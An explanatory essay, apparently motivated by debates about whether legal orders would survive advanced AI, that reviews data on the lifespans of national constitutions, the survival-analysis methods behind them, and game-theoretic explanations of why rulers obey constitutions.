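# How long national constitutions last, and what their record says about law surviving advanced AI

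## What a constitution is and when it counts as having failed

A constitution is the set of rules that settles who holds power in a state and what they may not do with it. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect such rules to protect people's property and rights even after AI systems outperform humans, because they consider legal orders stable. The record of national constitutions is evidence of how stable legal orders have been.

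The great majority of countries now have a written constitution, and the oldest still in force, that of the United States, took effect in 1789. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) estimated that more than half of national constitutions end before they are twenty years old. This figure measures how long documents last, so it is weaker evidence against the optimists than it first appears. A property owner cares whether the people who control the army and the tax office keep to the rules, and the rules they follow diverge from the written document more often than one might expect.

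### The text and the order

The *written constitution* is the formal document, or set of documents, that a state treats as its highest law. The *constitutional order* is the working rules, written or not, about who holds power and within what limits. Elkins and colleagues make much the same distinction between the "big C" Constitution and the "little c" constitution, and they study only the big-C kind for practical reasons. It is hard to say where the little-c constitution stops, and harder still to find every statute, ruling and custom that belongs to it in two hundred countries, whereas the adoption of a written constitution is a public act with a date.

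That choice leaves much of how a state is run outside the data. Only a third of the constitutions in force when they wrote had provisions on how legislators get their seats. Bhutan's 1907 document was 165 words long. Even a full text can be a poor guide to power. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton 2014) found that the president of the United States is, on paper, one of the weakest executives in the world, though most people would not describe the office that way. Ginsburg and Melton note that custom and the president's party in Congress can give an executive more power than the text grants.

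To decide which documents to include, Elkins and colleagues use a test with three conditions, any one of which is enough:

1. The document goes by the name of "Constitution", "Fundamental Law" or "Basic Law".
2. It contains explicit provisions that make it the highest law, either through entrenchment (making it harder to change than ordinary law) or through limits on future laws.
3. It changes the basic pattern of authority by establishing or suspending an executive or a legislature.

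About 90 percent of the documents qualify by name alone, and the other two conditions cover unusual cases. Saudi Arabia has no formal constitution and treats the Quran as its highest law. But three royal decrees of 1992 qualify under the third condition because they set up its system of government, its provinces and a consultative assembly. Israel's Basic Laws qualify by name, although an ordinary parliamentary majority can pass them.

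Britain fits none of this well. It has no single constitutional text, and much of its constitution consists of political practices that people came to accept as binding without anyone enacting them. Elkins and colleagues left Britain out of their 2007 sample, so a country that people often hold up as a model of legal continuity contributed nothing to their lifespan estimates. *The Constitutional Chronology* explains that the Comparative Constitutions Project, the research group that maintains the data, now includes a set of British statutes, using a definition from the Constitution Unit at University College London. The statutes give the project's coders texts to work with, but they don't establish when the British constitution began or what date would count as its end.

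### How a constitution ends

Elkins and colleagues sort constitutional changes by procedure. If the people making a change follow the existing constitution's amending rules, the change is an *amendment*, however sweeping. If they adopt a new constitution without following those rules, it is a *replacement*. By this definition the United States Constitution is a replacement, because its framers ignored their instructions and the procedure for revising the Articles of Confederation, the earlier charter. In a *suspension*, someone sets aside the constitution, or key parts of it, and adopts nothing new.

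The census by Elkins and colleagues covers 792 constitutional systems from 1789 to 2006. By the end of that period, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended, and 192 were still in force. They count a constitution's life from the year it was promulgated to the year it was replaced or formally suspended. They concede that this leans towards formalism when a constitution remains the law but has stopped having any effect in practice. If a ruler ignores a constitution without repealing it, it still counts as in force.

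The event that matters most for the argument about property and rights is a *breakdown*, which is the end of a constitutional order because those in power, or those who seize it, stop obeying its limits. Rules are *self-enforcing* when each powerful actor finds it worthwhile to obey them, given what the others will do, with no outside enforcer. An order breaks down when its central rules stop being self-enforcing. This can happen without any change to the text, and a legislature can replace the text without causing a breakdown if everyone keeps obeying the same rules.

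None of the usual datasets counts breakdowns directly. Constitutional chronologies record what happens to the text. In *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*, the Comparative Constitutions Project reports that its chronology now covers every adoption, amendment, suspension and reinstatement through 2025. The latest update added 81 entries, of which 74 are amendments and only four are new constitutions. The chronology also includes Syria's suspension of its constitution in 2025 and the interim charter that followed. The *Codebook — Constitutionalism and Democracy Dataset* (2017) is narrower, covering only "new" constitutions and leaving out suspended, reinstated, amended and interim ones. Coup datasets list illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive, whether or not the constitution survives. Democracy scores such as Polity rate each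 country's form of government year by year, so they capture changes of regime, including lawful and welcome ones.

A breakdown may appear in all of these or in none, depending largely on how a leader goes about it. According to Elkins and colleagues, an executive who wants more power than the constitution allows can either have it amended or reinterpreted, or replace or suspend it. Only replacement or suspension counts as the end of a constitution in the data. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from reelection in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Had he found the votes to amend the term limit away, he would still have stayed in office, but the 1934 constitution would have counted as surviving.

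On average, replacing a constitution changes it much more than amending it does. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 attributes and found that a replacement correlates with its predecessor at 0.53, while a text that has just gone through a year of amendments correlates with its earlier self at 0.98. Law and Whalen (2020), in *Constitutional Amendment Versus Constitutional Replacement*, used software to measure how much of the wording changed in more than a thousand constitutional changes over fifteen years. They too found that amendments are smaller on average, but the labels failed to distinguish major changes from minor ones. Some amendments were effectively replacements, but more often a "new" constitution was the old one with a few alterations.

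The two findings are compatible, since one concerns averages and the other concerns individual cases. Elkins and colleagues can also reply that their rule is based on procedure, not labels, but they rely on the label where the histories leave the procedure unclear. The more common error that Law and Whalen identify is the troubling one for anyone who reads "replaced" as "failed", because it means that an unknown share of the constitutions recorded as replaced were followed by nearly the same text.

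### Hard cases

Sweden's political order continued after its constitutional text was replaced. In 1809, after a coup against King Gustav IV Adolf, the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, adopted an Instrument of Government that divided power between itself and the crown. It lasted 165 years, until 1974, the fifth-longest lifespan in Ginsburg and Melton's table of enduring constitutions.

For at least the last sixty of those years, it described Sweden's government badly. Henrik Wenander, writing on Swedish legal history, says the king's counsellors held real political power by 1914. Sweden then adopted universal suffrage and parliamentary government without amending the central text to match, and even lawyers largely forgot that text. The Riksdag says in its official history, *The Instrument of Government*, that the main reason for a new document was that Sweden had become a parliamentary democracy,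 while under the old text the king still ruled the country. When the new Instrument took effect on 1 January 1975, Prime Minister Olof Palme and his ministers stayed in office. Some of the old written law also survived. The Government of Sweden's *The Constitution of Sweden* lists four fundamental laws, one of which, the Act of Succession, dates from 1810.

The survival tables therefore record the constitution as ending in 1974, when who governed hardly changed, and show no event around 1914, when a great deal had changed. The case also fits the procedural rule poorly, because the Riksdag passed the new Instrument itself, with broad agreement among the parties and apparently without bypassing the old amending rules. On a strict reading of the rule, 1974 looks like a very large amendment.

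Norway also moved from a monarchy with real powers to parliamentary government, but it did so by gradually amending its 1814 constitution. Ginsburg and Melton therefore treat that constitution as a single survivor, 200 years old when they wrote. The neighbouring country's constitution counts as having ended, though the political change was much the same. The difference has more to do with how legislators revised the text than with how secure anybody's rights were.

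Chile's 1980 constitution outlasted the regime that created it. General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship began with the coup of 1973, and he later commissioned the constitution to put into law what the regime was already doing. Chileans returned to democracy under the same document, with significant amendments. Anyone who dated Chile's upheavals by its new constitutions would place one in 1980, seven years after the coup, and would miss the return to democracy. The survival of the 1980 text therefore doesn't show that the political order of 1980 survived.

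The Dominican Republic is the extreme case in the other direction. By Elkins and colleagues' count, it wrote 29 constitutions between its independence in 1844 and 2006, more than any other state and roughly one every five and a half years, while the regime remained "consistently authoritarian". That description fits the period before the late 1970s better than the decades since. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dominican Republic, Constitutions*, virtually every new regime issued its own constitution to give itself validity, often with few changes of substance. The same entry counts 25 constitutions, not 29, which suggests how much the total depends on what a compiler accepts as new. Compilers still disagree about recent changes. HeinOnline (2025), a legal database, lists a Dominican constitution of 2024, but the four new constitutions in the Comparative Constitutions Project's latest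 update are those of Tunisia, Gabon, Togo and Guinea, so the project evidently classes the Dominican change as an amendment.

Haiti had 24 constitutions by the same count, and together with the neighbouring Dominican Republic it accounts for about 7 percent of all the constitutions in the census. An average over texts therefore gives these two countries far more weight than Sweden or Norway. It also treats each reissue as if it were a new test of whether constitutional government can last.

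South Korea did the opposite, overhauling its constitution repeatedly without formally replacing it. The country has had six republics, and according to Elkins and colleagues each involved a complete overhaul of the constitution through the formal amendment process. Two of those overhauls followed military seizures of power, in 1961 and in 1979–80. Yet in the preamble to the *Republic of Korea Constitution 1987*, the drafters say they "hereby amend" a constitution of July 1948, which had already been amended eight times. The project's online library, Constitute, therefore lists the document as *Korea (Republic of)'s Constitution of 1948 with Amendments through 1987*. By that count, South Korea's constitution is 78 years old, well past the usual lifespan, and neither coup ended it. The CIA, in its notes on national constitutions, says sources differ on whether South Korea's changes made new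 constitutions or revised an old one.

### How closely texts and regimes move together

To check whether these cases were unusual, Elkins and colleagues compared their chronology with Polity scores, counting a change of three or more points as a regime transition. About half of all constitutional replacements took effect within three years of a transition. The other half came when the form of government was fairly steady, at least as Polity measures it. They also found that countries with volatile democracy scores are more likely to replace their constitutions, but the correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 percent of the variation unexplained.

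Half is probably too high an estimate of the share of replacements that mark a breakdown, because many of the transitions were towards democracy. A new constitution after a dictator falls ends an existing order, but hardly one whose loss would worry someone counting on legal protection. On the other hand, three years is a narrow window. It excludes Chile's 1980 constitution if counted from the 1973 coup, although the two are clearly related.

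The link between regime change and constitutional replacement is even weaker for transitions to authoritarian rule, which matter most. A replacement came within three years of only a third of them, compared with about half of the transitions to democracy. Some of the remaining authoritarian leaders will have suspended the constitution, which the census does record, but others kept the old text and governed as they liked. Colombia kept one constitution from 1886 to 1991 through several regime transitions, including a period of military rule in the 1950s. Ginsburg and Melton credit Argentina's 1853 constitution with about 145 years by adding two periods, 1853 to 1966 and 1983 onwards, and the first includes the military coup of 1930.

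Counting the constitutions that have ended therefore overstates failures of order in countries like Sweden and the Dominican Republic, and misses them in countries like Colombia and South Korea. We have no particular reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Missing failures is more dangerous for anyone who hopes to rely on the law, because an old constitution still in force can make a country look safe when those in power have already stopped obeying it.

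## How long written constitutions last

Researchers can measure how long written constitutions usually last because the end of a constitution has a date, though it is an unreliable sign that a state's rulers have stopped obeying the law. Roughly half of constitutions end within 18 or 19 years, an estimate that is fairly consistent with other figures from the same data. Forecasting from this record also requires estimates of how the risk changes as a constitution ages, and the published ones are much less reliable.

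### Counting lifespans that have not finished

*Survival analysis* can estimate the typical lifespan of constitutions even though some are still in force. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts the years each constitution has been observed, without treating the present age of one still in force as its final lifespan. Averaging the ages of only the constitutions that have ended gives too low an answer, because it leaves out those still in force, including the longest-lasting of all. Adding these at their present ages helps, but the answer is still too low because none of them has ended yet.

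In an imaginary set of ten constitutions, six ended, at ages 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40, and four are still in force, at ages 8, 12, 30 and 60. For each age at which one ended, we calculate the share of constitutions known to have reached that age that lasted beyond it. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the estimated chance that a constitution survives past that age.

| Age at which one ends | Known to have reached that age | Share that got past it | Estimated share surviving |
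|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 10 | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 15 | 5 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 20 | 4 | 3/4 | 41% |
| 40 | 2 | 1/2 | 21% |

The eight-year-old constitution counts among those that reached ages 2 and 5, then drops out of the calculation without counting as an ending. Statisticians call such a case *censored*. The share surviving to age t is the product of (1 − d/n) over every age up to t at which a constitution ended, where d is the number that ended at that age and n the number that had reached it. The last column gives the *survival curve*, calculated this way, which is called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The curve first drops below one half at age 20, so the group's half-life, or median lifespan, is 20 years. The median of the six finished lifespans is only 12.5 years, and including the four survivors at their present ages raises it to 13.5.

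The *hazard rate* is the chance that a constitution ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Our ten constitutions were in force for a total of 202 years and six ended, so the average hazard is about 3 percent a year. The rate varies widely by age and is 1 in 10 at age two, zero at age three and 1 in 4 at age twenty. Researchers therefore smooth it by averaging over neighbouring ages, and the amount of smoothing affects the shape of the curve. There is also little evidence for the oldest ages in the table, and the estimate for age 40 rests on two constitutions.

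### The census

Elkins and colleagues applied these methods to their census of 792 constitutional systems. About a quarter were still in force at the end of 2006 and so count as censored. They estimate that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and 19 percent reach age 50. About 7 percent last less than two years. The true share is slightly higher, because the count leaves out a few that began and ended within one calendar year.

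The paper also gives a mean lifespan of 17 years, which can't come from the same survival curve. A mean that allows for constitutions still in force is roughly the sum of the shares surviving at each year of age. With half surviving to 18 and 19 percent to 50, the first fifty years contribute about 23 years to the mean, and the oldest texts add more. The 17 years appears to be the average time each constitution had been in force by 2006, whether or not it had ended. The paper's statistical models use 12,454 yearly observations, or about 16 years for each of the 792 constitutions. A new constitution's life expectancy is therefore probably well above 17 years, even though about half don't get past 18.

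The regional and period averages seem to have the same flaw, so they are better for comparing groups than for predicting how long a constitution will last.

### Regions and periods

Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last about three times as long in Western Europe as in Africa. Constitute Project's online *Timeline of Constitutions*, which uses a later version of the same chronology, gives average lifespans of 12.2 years for Africa, 14.4 for the Americas and 25.8 for Europe. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025), Brian Christopher Jones, a law lecturer at the University of Liverpool, also used a later version to calculate averages for three regions.

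| Region | Elkins and colleagues, to 2006 | Constitute Project, undated | Jones, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10.2 years | 12.2 | – |
| Latin America | 12.4 | 14.4 (all the Americas) | 15.2 (with the Caribbean) |
| Asia | 19 | – | – |
| Western Europe | 32 | 25.8 (all of Europe) | 43 (with the US and Canada) |
| Oceania | – | – | 52.2 |

The order of the regions is much more reliable than any of the numbers. The columns don't cover quite the same countries, and some of the increase over time is only because surviving constitutions got older. The averages also depend heavily on what is counted. Jones dates the British constitution from 1689, which by itself adds about three years to the average for Western Europe and North America. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* (Negretto 2011) reports a Western European mean of 76.6 years, based on a different count, which is more than double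 the figure in the first column.

Elkins and colleagues conclude from their averages that a citizen outside North America and Western Europe should expect to live under six or seven constitutions. That fits Africa, where constitutions last ten years on average and a seventy-year life would span seven of them, but in Asia the number would be closer to four.

They also found that lifespans have become shorter, from an average of 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since. Part of that fall may be an artefact. If the averages count surviving constitutions at their present ages, a constitution adopted in 1990 could contribute at most 16 years by 2006, however secure it was. They say in a footnote that the estimates allow for unfinished lifespans, but that is hard to reconcile with the overall mean. Their statistical model is better evidence because it compares hazard rates, so a young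 constitution isn't treated as a short-lived one. After adjusting for wars, coups, wealth and features of the text, they found that constitutions adopted since 1945 ended at about 1.7 times the rate of those adopted before 1919. The decline therefore looks real, though the drop from 21 to 12 years may exaggerate it.

Jones found the opposite in the regions he studied, where constitutions have generally lasted longer since World War II. France's 13 constitutions from before 1945 lasted about 12 years on average, and its two since then have averaged 39.5. Spain's average rose from 12 years to 29, and even the Dominican Republic's rose from 4.3 to 7.8. There are exceptions, such as Argentina, where the average fell from 37.5 years to about 15. For Latin America and the Caribbean as a whole, Jones gives 17.9 years before the war and 30.8 after it.

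Those last two figures are both higher than Jones's average of 15.2 years for all the region's constitutions, which would be impossible if all three were calculated the same way. The period figures are presumably averages of country averages. That method makes the region look more stable, because it gives a Caribbean island with one constitution since independence as much weight as Venezuela, which has had five since the war.

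The two findings can still both be true. Jones leaves out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, and most African states wrote their first constitutions after decolonization in the 1950s and 1960s. Short-lived constitutions in new states could have lowered the world average while those in older states became more stable. None of the 25 countries in Jones's Western European and North American group has adopted a new constitution in this century. For someone with property in one of those countries, the worldwide half-life probably understates how long the constitution's text will last.

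### Nineteen years, and where "nine" came from

The figure most often cited comes from a later book by the same three researchers, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009). According to the publisher's page, only half of constitutions last more than nine years, but the Cline Center at the University of Illinois prints the same description with "nineteen" in place of "nine".

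The book's figure for the life expectancy of constitutions is nineteen years, not nine. *Conclusion* (2012), the book's last chapter, which the publisher put online, says the figure matches the expiry date Thomas Jefferson proposed. Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after nineteen years, his estimate of how long it would take for most of the adults alive at any one time to die.

A median near nine wouldn't have been absurd, though. An October 2006 draft of the paper by Elkins and colleagues gave a median of eight years and a mean of 14.9. By July 2007 the median was 18. The jump would make sense if the draft used a plain median of ages and the later version allowed for constitutions still in force, as in the imaginary group, where the two methods gave 13.5 and 20 years. In any case, the figures of eight, nine, eighteen and nineteen that appear in different places all come from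 one project over three years.

Sources also differ on what the nineteen-year figure measures. The book's description calls it a median, its last chapter calls it a life expectancy, and Jones describes it as the predicted lifespan of the average constitution. The median reading fits the 2007 survival curve, which falls to one half at 18 years; a mean would have to be higher.

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimated a half-life of 16 years for democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005. The gap between 16 and 19 years is small enough that differences in which constitutions each group of researchers counted could explain it. Still, the estimate doesn't support the idea that democratic constitutions, as a class, outlast others.

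### A hazard rate that does not fit

If constitutions faced the same risk h of ending each year, the share left after t years would be (1 − h)^t. A half-life of 19 years implies that h is about 3.6 percent. The actual risk varies from year to year, but it must average about that much over the first 19 years.

The book itself gives a lower risk. Zachary Elkins's blog post *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), written shortly before publication, quotes a passage from the book's sixth chapter saying that the risk peaks at age fifteen, at roughly 27 endings per 1,000 constitutions a year, then falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. If the annual risk never exceeds 2.7 percent, about 60 percent of constitutions should still be in force after 19 years, and the half-life should be at least 25 years.

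The passage compares constitutions with Norwegian marriages, whose divorce rate peaked at 22 per 1,000 among couples who married in 1980. Even if the rate stayed at that peak every year, about two thirds of the couples would still be married after nineteen years. So constitutions can't both face a similar risk and lose half their number in that time.

Several things might account for the gap:

- **Suspensions.** The hazard might cover replacements only. Suspensions are about a seventh of all endings, so leaving them out would bring 3.6 percent down to about 3.1, which is still too high.
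- **Smoothing.** Averaging over neighbouring ages flattens peaks, and it tends to understate risk right at the start, where there are no earlier ages to average with. But suppose the 2.7 percent were correct from age five onwards. To have half left at 19, more than a quarter of constitutions would need to end before they were five. The 2007 census has only 7 percent ending before age two, so another fifth would have to end in the following three years.
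- **Different models.** The nineteen years is a prediction from a statistical model. The hazard may describe something else, such as a constitution with average characteristics, which could easily last longer than the typical one. The post doesn't give enough detail to check.

Smoothing probably explains some of it. The count of early endings is also uncertain, because Elkins and colleagues report figures that conflict. They say that 7 percent of constitutions ended within two years, but also that 15 percent of Latin American and African constitutions ended in their first year. Those two regions produced more than half of the world's constitutions, so their early endings alone imply that about 8 percent ended within one year worldwide.

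The published figures do not agree. The hazard in the blog post is the outlier, because a simple count from the 2007 paper gives a higher rate. The paper's models include 571 endings in 12,454 yearly observations, or 4.6 percent a year, which would give a half-life of about 15 years. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *CCP Data* page lists replication data for the 2009 book, so redrawing the curve could settle the question. Until then, 3.6 percent is a more defensible average for the early decades than anything under 3 percent.

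### Whether older constitutions are safer

A constitution's risk of ending could rise with age because its text goes out of date. In Germany's 1871 constitution, for example, 11 of the 78 articles dealt with railways and telegraphs. The risk could also fall as people get used to a constitution and build their institutions around it. Elkins and colleagues declined to predict which effect would be stronger.

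Their 2007 hazard curve has two peaks, with the greatest risk at around ages ten and thirty-five, and they saw little sign of constitutions becoming secure until almost fifty. The curve in their 2009 book has a single peak at fifteen and declines steadily afterwards. The underlying history can't have changed much in two years, so the second peak was probably a product of small numbers and smoothing, which makes it a poor basis for a theory.

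In both versions, the risk at age fifty is below its peak. The survival curve also shows a decline. The average hazard is 3.8 percent a year over the first 18 years, as the share of constitutions surviving falls to half, and 3.0 percent over the next 32 years, as it falls to 19 percent. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the share surviving at fifty as 25 percent, which would make the later hazard only 2.1 percent, close to the rates in the blog post. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two.

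The average hazard can also fall without any particular constitution getting safer. If half of all constitutions faced a constant 8 percent risk each year and the other half a constant 1 percent, the average risk would start at 4.5 percent. After thirty years most of the fragile ones would be gone, and the average risk among the survivors would be about 1.7 percent, although no constitution had become more secure. The regional differences suggest that at least some of this sorting happens. An old constitution in a turbulent country may therefore have survived by luck, and its risk may be higher than that of other constitutions the same age.

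There is very little data on constitutions older than fifty years. Nineteen percent of 792 is about 150, and fewer than that have been observed passing fifty, since many of the constitutions in force in 2006 were too young. Elkins and colleagues stopped their hazard curve at fifty years because the margins of error had become so wide. They point out that even very old constitutions can end, as Sweden's did at 165.

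By 2014, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, according to The Local, a news site that covered Ginsburg and Melton's 2014 paper on Norway. That share understates the chance of lasting 100 years, because constitutions adopted after 1914 weren't yet old enough. Fourteen cases, spread over two centuries and very different countries, also can't show whether a constitution is less likely to end at age 150 than at age 60.

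### The oldest constitutions and the newest

Jones's lists, with ages updated to 2026, include twelve constitutions in force that are more than a century old. Jones didn't cover Africa, Asia or Eastern Europe, so the table may be missing some from those regions.

| Country | Dated from | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1689 | 337 |
| United States | 1789 | 237 |
| Netherlands | 1814 | 212 |
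| Norway | 1814 | 212 |
| Belgium | 1831 | 195 |
| New Zealand | 1852 | 174 |
| Canada | 1867 | 159 |
| Luxembourg | 1868 | 158 |
| Tonga | 1875 | 151 |
| Australia | 1901 | 125 |
| Mexico | 1917 | 109 |
| Liechtenstein | 1921 | 105 |

The dates for Britain and New Zealand are matters of judgement, because each has a collection of laws and no single founding document. Argentina is missing because Jones counts its constitution from 1983, whereas Ginsburg and Melton also count the years before 1966, for a total of well over a century. The constitutions of Mexico and Liechtenstein both passed 100 years after 2014, so the number that have lasted a century has grown since Ginsburg and Melton's count.

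The Comparative Constitutions Project released the newest version of the chronology in 2026. It covers more than 20,600 country-years, but the announcement doesn't include a new total to replace the 792. The 2014 figure of about 900 probably includes older cases that the compilers added, as they did with Britain. New constitutions alone would have had to number more than a hundred in eight years, well above the usual pace.

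Constitutions seem to have ended less often in recent years than the long-run average predicts. With about 190 in force and an annual hazard of 3.6 percent, we should expect about seven endings a year, or fourteen over 2024 and 2025. The project's latest update lists four new constitutions, from Tunisia (2022), Gabon (2024), Togo (2024) and Guinea (2025). Three of these date from 2024 and 2025, and the suspension of Syria's constitution brings the total for those two years to four endings. The count could rise, since the project asks readers to report anything it missed, and two years is a short period. But the shortfall is big enough to suggest that the long-run average overstates the present risk to written constitutions, perhaps because so many of those now in force are past their riskiest years.

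There have been at least two more changes in 2026. Kazakhstan's new constitution took effect on 1 July after a March referendum, replacing the 1995 constitution after 31 years. The new constitution gives the president more power to dissolve parliament if legislators twice reject the president's nominees for key posts, according to *Kazakhstan’s New Constitution Takes Effect* (The Astana Times, 2026). In Guinea-Bissau, 70 percent of voters approved a new constitution with a stronger presidency, according to provisional results reported in *Guinea-Bissau Votes 70% for a Presidency With Far More Power* (Ncube, 2026).

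## Why a constitution with no outside enforcer is obeyed

If a tenant stops paying rent, the landlord can go to court, and the police will enforce the judgment. Citizens whose own government breaks its promises have no such enforcer, because the government commands the police. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, point out that citizens also lack a trader's usual remedy, which is to stop dealing with a cheat, since few can easily leave the country. They can still threaten to revolt together. Many theories of why rulers obey constitutions start from that threat and the reasons it often fails.

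### A ruler and two groups

The best-known version is a game devised by Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ. A ruler faces two groups, A and B, which can defeat the ruler only together. The ruler can respect both groups' rights, take from both, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist.

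*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) turned this into a laboratory game whose payoffs make the difficulty easy to see. When the ruler takes from a group, the group loses 6 but the ruler gains only 3, because the seizure destroys half the value. A ruler who takes from A alone passes 1 of the 3 to B. We assume that a group loses 1 by resisting, whether or not the resistance works. The table shows gains and losses compared with a year in which the ruler respects everyone's rights.

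| The ruler | The groups | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes from both | Neither resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Takes from both | Only A resists | +6 | −7 | −6 |
| Takes from both | Both resist | Defeated | −1 | −1 |
| Takes from A, pays B | Neither resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Takes from A, pays B | Only A resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Takes from A, pays B | Both resist | Defeated | −1 | −1 |

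When the ruler takes from both groups, each wants to resist only if the other does. When the ruler takes only from A, B is better off staying out whatever A does, because it gains 1 by doing nothing and loses 1 by joining a successful revolt. A expects this and doesn't resist either, since it would fail alone. If the game lasts a single round and everyone is selfish, the ruler always takes from somebody. Respect for rights is therefore not an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

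Playing the game year after year gives B a reason to help. Suppose everyone expects that if B abandons A now, the groups will never cooperate again and the ruler will take from both every year. If B values each year at 90 percent of the one before, those future losses are worth 54 today, while staying out saves it only 2. So B joins A, and a ruler who foresees this takes from nobody. With these payoffs, B would help even if it valued each year at only a quarter of the one before.

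However, the repeated game also has an equilibrium in which the ruler picks A as a permanent victim and B as a permanent ally. B then collects 1 every year and never has a reason to resist. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether B expects to be the next victim. If B is sure that A will resist and that the limits will then hold for good, a chance of slightly more than one in six that it will become a victim itself is enough to make helping worthwhile.

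Real rulers can also make B's calculation harder. A ruler who remembers past rounds can punish a disloyal ally by making it the next victim. Cason and Mui note that Weingast considered only how citizens could use the memory of past rounds against the ruler. In their experiments, participants playing leaders did punish disloyal allies this way. Leaders chose divide-and-conquer less often in repeated rounds than in a single round, but still at least half the time. The experimenters also tried shuffling the players' labels each round so that a leader couldn't tell which ally had rebelled, much as a secret ballot hides how each person voted. Allies then resisted significantly more often.

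Communication deterred leaders more than the selfish version of the theory predicts, since a purely selfish ally's promise to resist is worthless. In an earlier single-round experiment by Cason and Mui, leaders left everyone alone 7 percent of the time when the other players couldn't communicate, and 25 to 37 percent of the time when they could exchange non-binding messages. Apparently some people will pay to stop a leader from robbing someone else, and messages help them find each other. When Cason and Mui later had groups make each decision instead of individuals, the rates of resistance and divide-and-conquer stayed the same. However, the participants risked only small sums of money, while a real ruler can imprison people for sending messages.

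### What a written rule adds

A written constitution can change what A and B expect of each other, even though it doesn't change any payoff in the table. It does this by giving them a *focal point*, a publicly known solution that people converge on because each expects the others to. If the only rule is that the ruler must govern justly, A and B may disagree about whether this year's tax is unjust. If the rule is instead that no tax is lawful without a vote in parliament, both can see when the ruler has broken it, and each knows that the other can see it too.

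This also explains why copying a good constitution often fails. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) describes the rule of law as an equilibrium that arises from institutions, beliefs and behaviour together. A country can copy another's institutions quickly, but doing so doesn't make its people believe that others will defend them. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) observes that constitutions often come out of crises. This may be partly because a crisis makes everyone watch the same negotiation and learn what the others will fight for.

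Leeson and Suarez draw particularly on Mittal and Weingast's *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013) in listing three conditions that a constitution must meet to be self-enforcing. The limits on the ruler must be public and reasonably clear. Both the ruler and the citizens who make the bargain must gain from it, or one side will prefer to risk a fight. And the constitution must serve every group whose help a successful revolt would need, including groups that had no part in writing it.

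Leeson and Suarez test these conditions on Magna Carta, the charter of liberties that English barons forced on King John in 1215. John disregarded it within 90 days, and civil war resumed. Under his son, Henry III, the Crown reissued it several times, ending with the version of 1225, which did restrain the king. Leeson and Suarez find that the reissued charter, unlike the original, met all three conditions. The second condition seems especially relevant, because the 1215 text allowed a committee of 25 barons to seize the king's castles if he broke his word. Accepting that clause would have left him king in little more than name, and the reissues dropped it.

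The comparison is suggestive, but much else had changed by 1225. John had died in 1216, leaving the throne to a nine-year-old whose guardians needed the barons' support. John might have ignored a gentler text.

Another royal promise failed the third condition. In 1201 John confirmed a charter that gave England's small Jewish community the right to hold land, own goods and move freely. Edward I broke it in 1290 when he expelled the community. Leeson and Suarez say this happened because the charter benefited only a group whose support nobody needed for a successful revolt. The promise was written and public, but other groups lost nothing by letting the king break it.

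### Why losing parties accept elections

The political scientist Adam Przeworski applied similar reasoning to elections in *Democracy and the Market* (1991). A losing party will accept the result peacefully if it expects to gain more by waiting for the next election than by fighting over this one.

Suppose office is worth 1 per term, opposition is worth 0.4, and parties value each term at 80 percent of the one before. A party that has just lost an election, and has a 40 percent chance of winning each later one, can expect 2.96 from obeying. If it fights, it has a 60 percent chance of taking power permanently, but the fighting destroys a fifth of the value of office, so it can expect only 2.4. It therefore accepts defeat even though it would probably win the fight.

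The party will fight if the winners take everything, because opposition is then worthless and obeying is worth only 1.6. It will also fight if opposition is still worth 0.4 but the party has no hope of winning again, because obeying is then worth 2.0. Safeguards for losers and a real chance of returning to power therefore both help to keep the peace.

The safeguards can be unattractive. Alberts and colleagues argue that many successful democratizations gave special protection to groups that could have wrecked them, for example by giving an old elite more seats than its votes justified. On their account, supporters and opponents of democracy must each be able to punish the other for breaking the bargain, so a group that can't threaten anyone has no such claim to protection.

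If the threat of revolt restrains rulers, elections are still useful because they give everyone the same news at the same time. Citizens can argue for years about whether a government has become corrupt, but if a president loses a vote and refuses to leave, the breach is hard to miss. Stealing an election quietly is safer for a ruler than openly defying the result, because it leaves people unsure whether there is anything to resist.

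### The people who carry out orders

Rulers may obey a constitution because of the people who carry out their orders, rather than because of ordinary citizens. González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008), in *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity*, start from the fact that rulers can't govern without *administrators*, a term that includes armies, tax collectors, courts, feudal lords and self-governing towns. If administrators refuse an order, the ruler has fewer means left to punish them, so they can defy the ruler more safely than ordinary citizens can. On this view, constitutional rights reflect which groups the ruler needs in order to govern.

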